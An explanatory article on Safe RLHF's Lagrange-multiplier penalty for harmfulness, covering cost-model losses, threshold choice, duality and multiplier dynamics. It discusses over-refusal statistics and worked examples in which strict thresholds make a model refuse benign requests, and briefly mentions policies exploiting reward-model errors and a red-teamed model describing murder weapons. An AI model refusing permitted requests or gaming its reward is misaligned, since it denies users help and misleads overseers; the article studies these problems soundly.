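# Adjusting the harmlessness penalty during RLHF with a Lagrange multiplier

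## Background: two training goals and a penalty with an adjustable weight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Chatbot developers usually want those responses to be helpful and rarely harmful. Some methods maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harmfulness. They enforce the limit with a penalty whose weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises during training while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model meets it. The best known of these methods is Safe RLHF, which a group at Peking University published in 2023.

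### How RLHF works

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores how good a response is. Finally, they let the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this step, researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

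The preferences come in pairs. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training the reward model means minimising the average of −log P over the choices that annotators made. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. This doesn't matter when the aim is only to push the score up. But a limit on a score needs a fixed zero point, so a method that caps harmfulness has to get one from somewhere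 else. Safe RLHF gets it from extra labels that mark each response as safe or harmful.

A reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases the score far enough tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It equals zero when the two models are identical. The weight β is normally constant. A run that also penalises harmfulness therefore has two penalties.

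Most work on this subject trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In PPO, a second network predicts the policy's expected score. Training makes choices that beat the prediction more likely and choices that fall short less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability very far in one update. GRPO has no second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Both algorithms can include a harmfulness penalty by subtracting it from the score.

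### Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A model that declines every request avoids giving harmful answers but is of little use. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness with the question of how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns about the legal risks. The other is complete and well organised, so it is more helpful but also more harmful. An annotator who can record only one preference has to decide how to balance the two qualities, and the label doesn't show how they weighed them. Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, alongside the reward model.

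A chatbot can fail in two ways, which Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) define in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Harmful compliance is producing unsafe content in response to a toxic prompt, and over-refusal is declining a benign one. They measured both rates in 21 open-weight models, with other language models as judges. On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that look dangerous, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had 0.26% over-refusal and 29.71% harmful compliance. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032).

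The trade-off may still be real. These models come from developers with different data and training methods, so comparing them cannot show what happens to a single model when its developer pushes harder on safety. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can make a model over-cautious, so that it might refuse a harmless prompt such as "How to kill a python process". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that when developers fine-tune a model on harmful queries paired with refusals, the model learns to react to whatever cues those queries contain, including innocent ones. That account concerns training on written refusals, not reinforcement learning, but a harmfulness penalty could plausibly have a similar effect.

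The limit in these methods restricts harmful compliance only. A needless refusal loses some reward, because it is unhelpful, but it breaks no limit.

### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

The most direct way to combine the two goals is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), an OpenAI paper on simulated robots, raises two objections to this. The first is that a designer cannot know beforehand which weight corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The second is that a fixed weight does not address safety during training, even if the final agent behaves well. The first objection applies to both robots and language models, but the second matters more for a robot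 that can hit someone while it learns than for a language model training out of public reach.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, explains the alternative using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, instead of choosing the fine as usual, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

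In symbols, let R(π) be the average reward of a policy π, C(π) its average cost, and b the cost threshold, the highest average cost allowed. The problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

R is the objective and the inequality is the constraint. The Lagrangian combines them in one expression, with a multiplier λ that may not be negative:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier λ that minimizes it. If a policy exceeds the threshold, the bracket is positive, so L falls without bound as λ grows. For a policy within the threshold, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain reward. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the threshold.

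As a made-up example, suppose the highest average reward a model can reach at average cost c is 8c − c², for c between 0 and 4, and the cost threshold is 1. With no penalty, the model settles at a cost of 4 and a reward of 16. A fixed weight of 2 lowers the cost to 3, which is still too harmful, and a fixed weight of 8 lowers both the cost and the reward to 0. The right weight is 6, which gives a cost of exactly 1 and a reward of 7, but a designer using a fixed weight has to guess that value.

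Primal-dual training finds it by alternation. It improves the policy at the current multiplier, measures the average cost, and then adds a small multiple of the excess, C(π) − b, to the multiplier, stopping at zero if the result would be negative. Starting from 2 and adding half the excess each time, the multiplier in the example moves to 3, then 3.75, then about 4.3, and so on towards 6. (This supposes that the policy adapts completely before each change of λ, which does not happen in a real run.)

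The multiplier can also be read as the amount of reward gained per extra unit of cost allowed. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that, where strong duality holds and the best achievable value varies smoothly, the optimal multiplier equals the rate at which that value changes as the constraint moves. In the example, loosening the threshold from 1 to 1.1 raises the best reward from 7 to 7.59, or roughly six units of reward per unit of cost. A high multiplier at the optimum thus means that tightening the chosen threshold would lose a lot of reward per unit of cost, not that the model is especially safe.

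Under a related rule, complementary slackness, if the multiplier is positive at the optimum, the constraint binds. This means that the average cost equals the threshold, so the model is exactly as harmful, on average, as its designer allowed. If the average cost is below the threshold, the multiplier is zero. With a threshold of 5 in the example, the model would stay at its preferred cost of 4 and the penalty would disappear.

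### Duality and Slater's condition

All this assumes that some multiplier leads to the right policy, which is a question about duality. For a given λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. Weak duality means that g(λ) is never lower than the best reward obtainable within the limit. It holds for every problem of this form because the penalty term is either zero or a bonus for a policy that respects the limit. In the example, g(2) is 11, g(6) is 7 and g(8) is 8. Strong duality means that the lowest value of g equals the best reward within the limit. It holds in the example, where both are 7, but it can fail in other problems.

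Suppose a model can either answer everything, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or refuse everything, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The threshold is again 1. Only refusal meets it, so the best permitted reward is 0, but the minimum of g is 2.5. Answering everything maximises L when λ is below 2.5, and refusing everything does when λ is above 2.5. No value of λ makes a compromise the only maximiser. The gap between 0 and 2.5 closes if the model may randomise, because answering a quarter of the time gives an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 2.5.

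Language models do randomise. Average reward and average cost are both linear in the probabilities of the responses, so the problem is convex over the set of all possible probability distributions. Roughly, this means that a mixture of allowed policies is also allowed, and its reward is no worse than the average of theirs. For convex problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe give a sufficient condition for strong duality, known as Slater's condition, which here requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the threshold, C(π) < b. The same condition guarantees that an optimal multiplier exists. If no policy can meet the threshold, the multiplier keeps increasing.

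Slater's condition looks easy to satisfy for a chatbot. A model that refuses everything is enough, provided that the cost model scores refusals below the threshold, although nobody wants to release such a model. A more serious difficulty is that developers adjust a neural network's parameters and do not set response probabilities directly. The problem is not convex in those parameters, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over.

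### Origins in safe reinforcement learning

The formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process, which predates language models. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent takes an action at each step, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The constrained version adds one or more costs and caps the expected total of each. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In the 1990s, Altman used a Lagrangian approach in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* to reduce such problems to linear programs, and proved that there is no duality gap under suitable conditions.

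Linear programs suit problems small enough to write out in full. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives algorithms that use sampled experience instead. They estimate the gradient of the Lagrangian and update the policy and the multiplier in opposite directions along it. Under conditions that include strict feasibility, they converge to locally optimal policies. Dai and colleagues cite this paper as the source of their scheme in Safe RLHF, but they use a different constraint. Chow and colleagues limited either the probability of a very costly outcome or the average cost over the worst outcomes. Safe RLHF limits the average cost over all responses, which is a weaker constraint because very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

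Ray and colleagues combined the multiplier with PPO and called the result PPO-Lagrangian. In their benchmark, simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Results are averaged over 18 environments and scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess over the limit to 0.026, but its return, the total reward per episode, fell to 0.24. Constrained policy optimization, a rival method that recomputes its penalty at every update, had a return of 0.784 and an excess of 0.593. With PPO-Lagrangian, the four-legged robot, the hardest of the three to control, stayed close to the limit but accomplished nothing, with a return of 0.0. Enforcing the limit clearly reduced the return in these tests, though Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that better performance may be possible.

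They also argue that developers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. This answers the objection that constraints merely move the problem, because somebody still has to write a correct cost function. They recommended research on combining constraints with learning from human data, which Safe RLHF does for language models.

Moving from robots to chatbots raises three questions. The first is how developers set the threshold and what it permits, since the average output of a learned cost model is harder to understand than a limit of twenty-five unsafe steps. The second is how the multiplier behaves during training. Average cost alone cannot answer this because, as Ray and colleagues concede, a run with violent swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one. The third is whether the trained chatbot stays within its limit by answering more carefully or by declining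 requests that it ought to answer.

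## How Safe RLHF works, step by step

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B, and produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected prompts, sampled several responses to each from the current model, had annotators label the responses, and trained a reward model and a cost model on the labels. They then trained the policy with PPO while a multiplier set the weight of the cost. Before rounds two and three, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. For example, when asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined but then described suitable knives and guns before declining again.

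### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Annotators first read a prompt with one response and check the pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A question about how to commit murder can be labeled safe if the response refuses, because the label covers the whole exchange. Annotators then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. Each prompt has three to six responses, which gives 3 to 15 pairs of responses to learn from.

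Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had developed this scheme for *BeaverTails*, a dataset from the same university. In their example of the separation, a user asks for instructions on making methamphetamine. A detailed recipe ranks high for helpfulness, because that ranking is based only on how well a response meets the request, but it is also extremely harmful. For the harmlessness ranking, they required every safe response to rank above every harmful one, so the ranking adds new information only among safe responses or among harmful ones. This rule keeps the labels and rankings consistent, but a wrong label in the first stage will also distort the ranking in the second. To limit this, annotators could flag a label that looked wrong, and the research team then rechecked the comparisons involved.

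Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues had annotators go through the first round's responses again and give a single overall preference. They agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. All three figures are low, but the gain is larger than it looks because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

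The *BeaverTails* figures make the gain from separate rankings less certain. In the larger version of that dataset, which has 333,963 annotated question-answer pairs, Ji and colleagues found agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness rankings and 60.91% on harmlessness rankings. Although these rankings were separate, agreement was about the same as for the combined preference in Safe RLHF. The responses differ, so this is not a direct test, but agreement seems to vary between datasets by about as much as separating the rankings appears to raise it. Agreement on the safe-or-harmful label was much higher, at 81.68%, which matters because this label determines where the cost model puts its zero.

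Dai and colleagues also report that their approval rate for annotators' work fell from at least 90% to below 80% when annotators gave a single preference. The 90% is partly a result of their quality control, because they inspected at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if 90% of the sampled labels passed.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the group, refines the harm labels with 19 categories and three levels of severity, annotated jointly by humans and an AI system. The cost model still receives only a harmful or harmless label, so only the rankings distinguish a minor harm from a catastrophic one. The paper also compares training on separate and single preferences. With a model built on Llama 2, the version trained on separate preferences beat its starting point on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% for the version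 trained on single preferences. With the original Alpaca, the figures were almost equal, at 86.5% and 86.1%. But the runs on separate preferences used Safe RLHF and those on single preferences used ordinary RLHF, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the labels.

### The reward loss and the cost loss

The reward model and the cost model both begin as copies of LLaMA-7B. Dai and colleagues replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number and train the whole network on the annotators' choices. For the reward model, let y₁ be the more helpful of two responses to a prompt and y₂ the less helpful one. The loss is

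L_R = −average of log σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the background section, and it leaves the zero point open. In fact it leaves more open than one constant. Annotators only ever compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added for every prompt without changing the loss. For the reward this does no damage, because the policy also chooses only among responses to the prompt in front of it. It would ruin a limit on average cost, which adds up scores from thousands of different prompts.

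The cost model's loss fixes the zero with the safety labels. Let y₁ now be the more harmful of the two responses, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. Then

L_C = −average of log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − average of [log σ(s₁C(y₁)) + log σ(s₂C(y₂))]

The first part of the loss is the same pairwise comparison as before, applied to harm. The labels add little to the loss when harmful responses have clearly positive costs and harmless ones have clearly negative costs, and they add more when a cost has the wrong sign.

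Suppose the cost model scores a harmful response +2 and a harmless response −1. The comparison contributes about 0.05 to the loss and the labels contribute 0.44, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both scores gives +5 and +2. The comparison still contributes 0.05 because the gap is the same, but the harmless response now has a positive score, which wrongly marks it as harmful, so the total rises to 2.18.

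Dai and colleagues interpret each harmful or harmless label as an extra pairwise comparison. They posit, for each prompt, a response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). A harmful label then means that y is more harmful than y₀, and a harmless label means the reverse, so nobody has to write y₀ to make the comparison. Because the boundary response has zero cost for every prompt, costs are meant to be comparable across prompts, though how well a trained cost model achieves this is an empirical matter.

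Both parts of the loss seem necessary. When Dai and colleagues trained on harm rankings without the labels, the sign of the score matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time, and no other cut-off separated the two groups. Leaving out the rankings also gave worse results. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per harm category, and used either their average or their highest output as the cost. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting policies to Alpaca-7B on harmlessness in 59.07% and 64.50% of comparisons, against 82.57% with the cost model. Ji and colleagues suggest that counting categories is a poor measure of harm, because a response that falls under several is not necessarily worse than one that falls under a single category.

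In rounds two and three, both losses also include a term equal to 0.01 times the average squared score. This term pulls scores towards zero, which affects the scale on which any cost threshold has to be set.

### From every response to the average response

What Dai and colleagues want at first is a policy that maximises average reward while never giving a harmful response:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

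The Safe RLHF paper notes that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every response is harmless. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every sequence of words some probability, however small, so harmful text is always possible and no such model can satisfy the constraint if it is taken literally.

They therefore replace it with a constraint on the average:

J_C(θ) = average of C(y, x) + d ≤ 0

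Here θ is the policy's parameters and d is a number the designer picks. The cost threshold b in the background section equals −d, so d = 3 means the average cost must be −3 or lower. In slides on the work, Dai and colleagues call d a hyperparameter "to overshoot the constraint". A positive d requires the average to be somewhat safer than the boundary, which leaves a margin for responses on the unsafe side. It does not guarantee that every response is safe, since the limit still applies only to the average.

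With J_R(θ) for the average reward, the problem to solve becomes

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ)]

This is the Lagrangian from the background section with its sign reversed, because machine learning software usually minimises a loss. Training alternates between updating θ and updating λ, as in any primal-dual method.

### The loss that trains the policy

PPO needs a score for each token, but the reward and cost models score whole responses. Dai and colleagues assign the score to the last token and give the earlier ones zero. The KL penalty applies at every token. Write k for the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The 2023 version of the paper splits the penalty equally between reward and cost:

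r̂ = r − (β/2)k

ĉ = c + (β/2)k

Moving away from the starting model thus lowers the reward and raises the cost. PPO then computes two advantages, which measure how far the reward and the cost were above or below a network's predictions. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, an earlier paper on simulated robots, gives a reason for predicting the reward and the cost separately. A single network that predicted the combined score r − λc would have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changed, and λ may change quickly.

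The training loss combines the two:

L(θ) = [L_reward(θ) − λ L_cost(θ)] / (1 + λ)

L_reward and L_cost are the usual PPO losses, calculated from the reward and cost advantages. Minimizing a PPO loss normally raises the corresponding score, so the minus sign on the L_cost term makes training lower the cost instead.

The factor 1/(1 + λ) has several effects, which become visible when r̂ and ĉ are put back in. Leaving PPO's clipping rule aside, the policy maximises

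(r̂ − λĉ) / (1 + λ) = r/(1 + λ) − λc/(1 + λ) − (β/2)k

The reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so the weights always add up to one. At λ = 1, each weight is one half. At λ = 5, the reward's weight is one sixth and the cost's is five sixths. The KL weight stays at β/2 for any λ, because the two halves of the penalty add up to (1 + λ)(β/2)k, which is then divided by 1 + λ.

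*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses the same factor and explains why. If the penalty is simply λ times the cost, a large λ makes the network updates very large, which can destabilise learning. After the division, even a huge λ can at most make the policy train only to reduce cost.

A less obvious consequence follows if one multiplies everything by 1 + λ again, which does not change the best policy for a given λ. The policy is then maximising

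r − λc − (β/2)(1 + λ)k

The KL penalty grows relative to the reward as the multiplier increases, from β/2 at λ = 0 to β at λ = 1 and 3β at λ = 5. A high multiplier therefore keeps the policy closer to the starting model while also pushing it away from responses the cost model rates as harmful. In the first round, the starting model is Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts, so the two effects partly oppose each other.

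In the conference version of the paper, Dai and colleagues put the full β into both the reward and the cost, which makes the constant KL weight β instead of β/2 and doubles the three values above. Both versions list β = 0.1, so the KL weight in the Beaver runs was either 0.05 or 0.1, depending on which formula the training code followed.

In the reward loss, clipping removes the incentive to raise a good token's probability by more than 10% in one update. The cost loss has to make costly tokens less likely instead. Both versions print the same clipping formula for cost as for reward, with only the sign in front changed, and this formula does not remove the incentive to keep lowering a costly token's probability. This may be only a notation error. An implementation avoids the problem if it first merges the two advantages into one, using the weights above, and then clips once.

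Finally, Dai and colleagues add γ times a supervised loss on the Alpaca instruction data, which helps the model keep its general abilities. They used Alpaca because they had no access to LLaMA's pretraining data. The supervised term is not divided by 1 + λ, so its weight does not depend on the multiplier.

### How the multiplier moves

After each policy update, the multiplier changes by the rule

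ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J_C

where k now counts steps and α is a learning rate. J_C is the measured average cost plus d, so it is the violation when positive and the slack when negative. Taking exponentials gives λ(k+1) = λ(k) · exp(α λ(k) J_C).

The rule updates ln λ so that λ always stays above zero. The extra factor of λ(k) appears because the update follows the gradient of λJ_C, and the derivative of λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C. For small steps, λ changes by about α λ² J_C. For the same violation, a multiplier of 2 therefore moves about four times as far as a multiplier of 1, and a multiplier of 0.1 moves about a hundredth as far. The more common rule, described in the background section and given as standard in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, instead adds α J_C to λ and stops at zero.

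Take the first round's settings, α = 0.01 and a starting λ of 1, and suppose that the average cost exceeds the threshold by 5. After one step λ is exp(0.05), or about 1.05, much the same as under the additive rule. If the violation stays at 5, the two rules soon part. Treating the steps as continuous turns the update into dλ/dk = αλ²J_C, and the solution is

λ(k) = λ(0) / (1 − α λ(0) J_C k)

With these numbers, it is 1/(1 − 0.05k), which becomes infinite at step k = 20. The actual rule updates in discrete steps and lags slightly behind this formula.

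| Step | Safe RLHF's rule | Continuous approximation | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 3.56 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 15.6 | infinite | 2 |
| 22 | 188 | – | 2.1 |

One step later, at step 23, the multiplier would exceed two million.

The decline is slow by comparison. With α = 0.04, the value in rounds two and three, a starting λ of 1 and a constant slack of 3, the approximation gives λ(k) = 1/(1 + 0.12k), which is about 0.45 after 10 steps, 0.08 after 100 and 0.03 after 300. The additive rule would reach zero at the ninth step. Complementary slackness requires a multiplier of exactly zero for a policy that stays within its limit, but the multiplier in Safe RLHF never reaches zero, so a little of the penalty always remains. At λ = 0.03, the cost has only 3% of the combined weight.

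Each step of this formula changes 1/λ, rather than λ, by a fixed amount, so λ rises slowly after a long period of compliance. After 300 steps with a slack of 3, the policy would have to exceed the limit by 3 for another 300 steps before λ returned to 1. Under the same violation, an additive multiplier starting from zero would reach 1 in nine steps. Whether this slow recovery is a flaw depends on how suddenly a policy can become harmful again late in training.

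Very large multipliers cause the opposite problem, because downward steps also grow with λ. If λ had reached 188, as in the table, and the violation of 5 then became a slack of 5, a single step would cut λ to about 0.015. If the violation of 5 then returned, λ would take nearly 1,300 steps to get back to 1.

This is an idealisation. In a real run, a rising λ makes the policy safer, so the violation shrinks before λ can grow out of control. The measured J_C also cannot jump from 5 to −5 in one step. Dai and colleagues estimate it from a moving average of the cost model's outputs, without the KL term, which smooths out chance differences between small batches of prompts but delays the response. If the average covers ten steps with equal weight and the true J_C drops at once from 5 to −5, the average stays positive for four more steps, and λ keeps rising although the policy already complies.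 Dai and colleagues do not give the length of their average.

The Safe RLHF paper also doesn't mention a cap on λ or a delay before its first update, either in the equations or in the list of settings. Released training code can include such safeguards even when the paper doesn't mention them, so the explosion in the table describes the published rule and doesn't predict what would happen in an actual run. Some later methods do state a cap. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), which uses a different training algorithm, tried caps of 5 and 10 and got the same reward and cost scores to four decimal places. The multiplier probably never reached 5 in those runs, in which case the test shows only that neither cap took effect.

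### The settings of the three rounds

Dai and colleagues changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α of the multiplier | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight γ of the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

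After the first round, the limit became stricter and the multiplier reacted faster. With a constant violation of 5, the multiplier in the continuous approximation becomes infinite at step 20 in the first round, step 10 in the second and step 5 in the third. The second round is slower than the third only because its multiplier starts at 0.5 instead of 1. Dai and colleagues do not explain why they halved the starting value and then restored it.

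The cost model and the starting model for the KL penalty changed along with the settings. Each round's cost model is trained on that round's labels, so a cost of −3 may not mean the same thing in rounds two and three. In round two, the starting model for the KL penalty is Beaver-v1 instead of Alpaca-7B, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves within a round but not over all three.

The data also changed between rounds. In the first round, 3,491 of 5,318 prompts were safety-related prompts that the model did not yet handle safely. The third round had 942 such prompts out of 5,550, plus 636 from the researchers' attacks. The number of response pairs in which both responses were harmful fell from 13,687 to 1,973, as expected if the policy is getting safer, but this leaves the later cost models with far fewer examples of harm to learn from. About 1,500 prompts in each round were unrelated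 to safety. The same prompts are used to train the policy, so J_C is an average over this mixture and would change if the mixture did.

The multiplier and human judgement about when to stop training both affect the final balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for too long against fixed reward and cost models teaches a policy to exploit their errors, so Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from different points in a run. They used a small human evaluation together with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds, and kept a checkpoint that had learned enough without being overtrained. The Beaver models are therefore not necessarily the last checkpoints from their runs. Dai and colleagues selected checkpoints the same way for the methods they compared with Safe RLHF, which makes the comparison fairer.

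Collecting and checking labels takes most of the time in a round. Annotation took about two weeks and quality control another, while training took 10 to 20 hours. Dai and colleagues put the total cost at around $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment.

Other researchers can reuse most of these settings, but apparently not the threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reran Safe RLHF as a baseline with the published hyperparameters but set new thresholds. It used −4 for a Llama model, whose average cost was already low before training, and 0.8 for a Qwen model, which it judged to need a looser limit.

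## What the cost threshold measures and how it is chosen

In Safe RLHF, the threshold limits the average output of the cost model, so −3 is a score, not a percentage or a count of harmful responses. If the cost model is well calibrated, σ(C) is the probability that an annotator would label a single response with cost C as harmful. That probability is 50% at a cost of 0, about 5% at −3, and less than one in 100,000 at −12.

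The average score does not determine what fraction of a model's responses are harmful. If all of the responses score −3, about 5% of them are harmful. If half score −12 and half score 6, the average is also −3, but about half are harmful.

Dai and colleagues introduce the threshold d to control the probability of harmful responses, but they do not derive it from a target probability or explain why they chose 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards. On their evaluation prompts, annotators judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful, a rate that could not have been calculated from the threshold of −3.

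The threshold also depends on how well the cost model separates safe responses from harmful ones. Dai and colleagues report these accuracies on test data, where the last column refers to a model trained on data from all three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the safe-or-harmful label | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Picks the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

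In rounds two and three, the cost model put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero. The test data changed between rounds, so accuracy may have dropped because the responses became harder to judge, not because the cost model became worse. Either way, the threshold became stricter just as zero became a less reliable boundary between harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but a harmful response that scores −10 by mistake lowers the average cost far more than one that scores −0.5.

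### What different thresholds require

Suppose that half of the prompts are harmful and half are benign, and that responses have these made-up scores:

| Prompt and response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model complies | 4 | 8 |
| Harmful, model refuses | 0 | −8 |
| Benign, model answers | 4 | −2 |
| Benign, model refuses | 0 | −6 |

Refusing a benign request has a lower cost than answering it, on the assumption that a refusal contains even less that could be harmful. Let q be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and p the share of benign prompts that it refuses. Without a KL penalty,

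average cost = ½[8(1 − q) − 8q] + ½[−2(1 − p) − 6p] = 3 − 8q − 2p

average reward = 4 − 2q − 2p

Refusing all harmful requests lowers the average cost by 8 and the average reward by 2, a loss of 0.25 reward per unit of cost removed. Refusing all benign requests also lowers the reward by 2 but lowers the cost by only 2, a loss of 1 reward per unit. The best policy within the threshold therefore refuses benign requests only if refusing every harmful one isn't enough to meet the threshold.

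| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Harmful share of all responses | Average reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 0% | 31.25% | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 75% | 0% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.25 to 1 |
| −6 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| −7 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 or more |

At a threshold of 0, the model still complies with 62.5% of harmful requests. The designer presumably wants the result at −5, where the model refuses all harmful requests and no benign ones. Lowering the threshold to −6 as a precaution does not reduce harm further, and it makes the model refuse half of all benign requests. Below −7, no policy meets the threshold, and the multiplier rises until it reaches a cap, if there is one. With a KL penalty, the model would refuse some benign requests before it refused all harmful ones.

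The right threshold also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. If only a fifth are harmful, the average cost is −3.2q − 3.2p. A model that complies with every harmful request then has an average cost of 0, so a threshold of 0 has no effect. A threshold of −5, which was ideal before, would make the model refuse about 56% of benign requests. This matters for Safe RLHF because the share of safety-related prompts changed from round to round.

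### Safety compensation

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" when very safe responses offset harmful ones. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a threshold of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

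To test whether this matters in training, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts. Its average cost at the start was above the threshold of 0 on one set, close to it on another and below it on the third. On the third set, the cost model still classified nearly half of its responses as unsafe. Safe RLHF did not make the model any safer there, as complementary slackness predicts, because the multiplier falls towards zero when the average cost is already below the threshold. By the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with a few responses with Peng and colleagues' method, RePO.

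RePO replaces the cost C with max(C, 0) and requires the average of this quantity to be zero. A response with a cost of −10 counts as 0, so it cannot offset the positive cost of a harmful response. In the example with two kinds of prompt, complying with a harmful request still has a cost of 8, and every other response has a cost of 0. Once the penalty weight exceeds 0.5, the best policy refuses all harmful requests and answers all benign ones. The designer doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the result depends on whether the cost model's zero correctly separates safe responses from harmful ones.

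After each batch, RePO updates the penalty weight by

λ ← min(λ + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max)

The average of max(C, 0) cannot be negative, so the weight never decreases. Peng and colleagues therefore do not regard it as a Lagrange multiplier. They avoid ordinary primal-dual training because it relies on strong duality, which is likely to fail here. Slater's condition requires a policy whose average is strictly below the limit of zero, which is impossible. A language model that samples its responses will occasionally produce an unsafe one, so the weight tends to keep growing towards its cap. Peng and colleagues set the cap to 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

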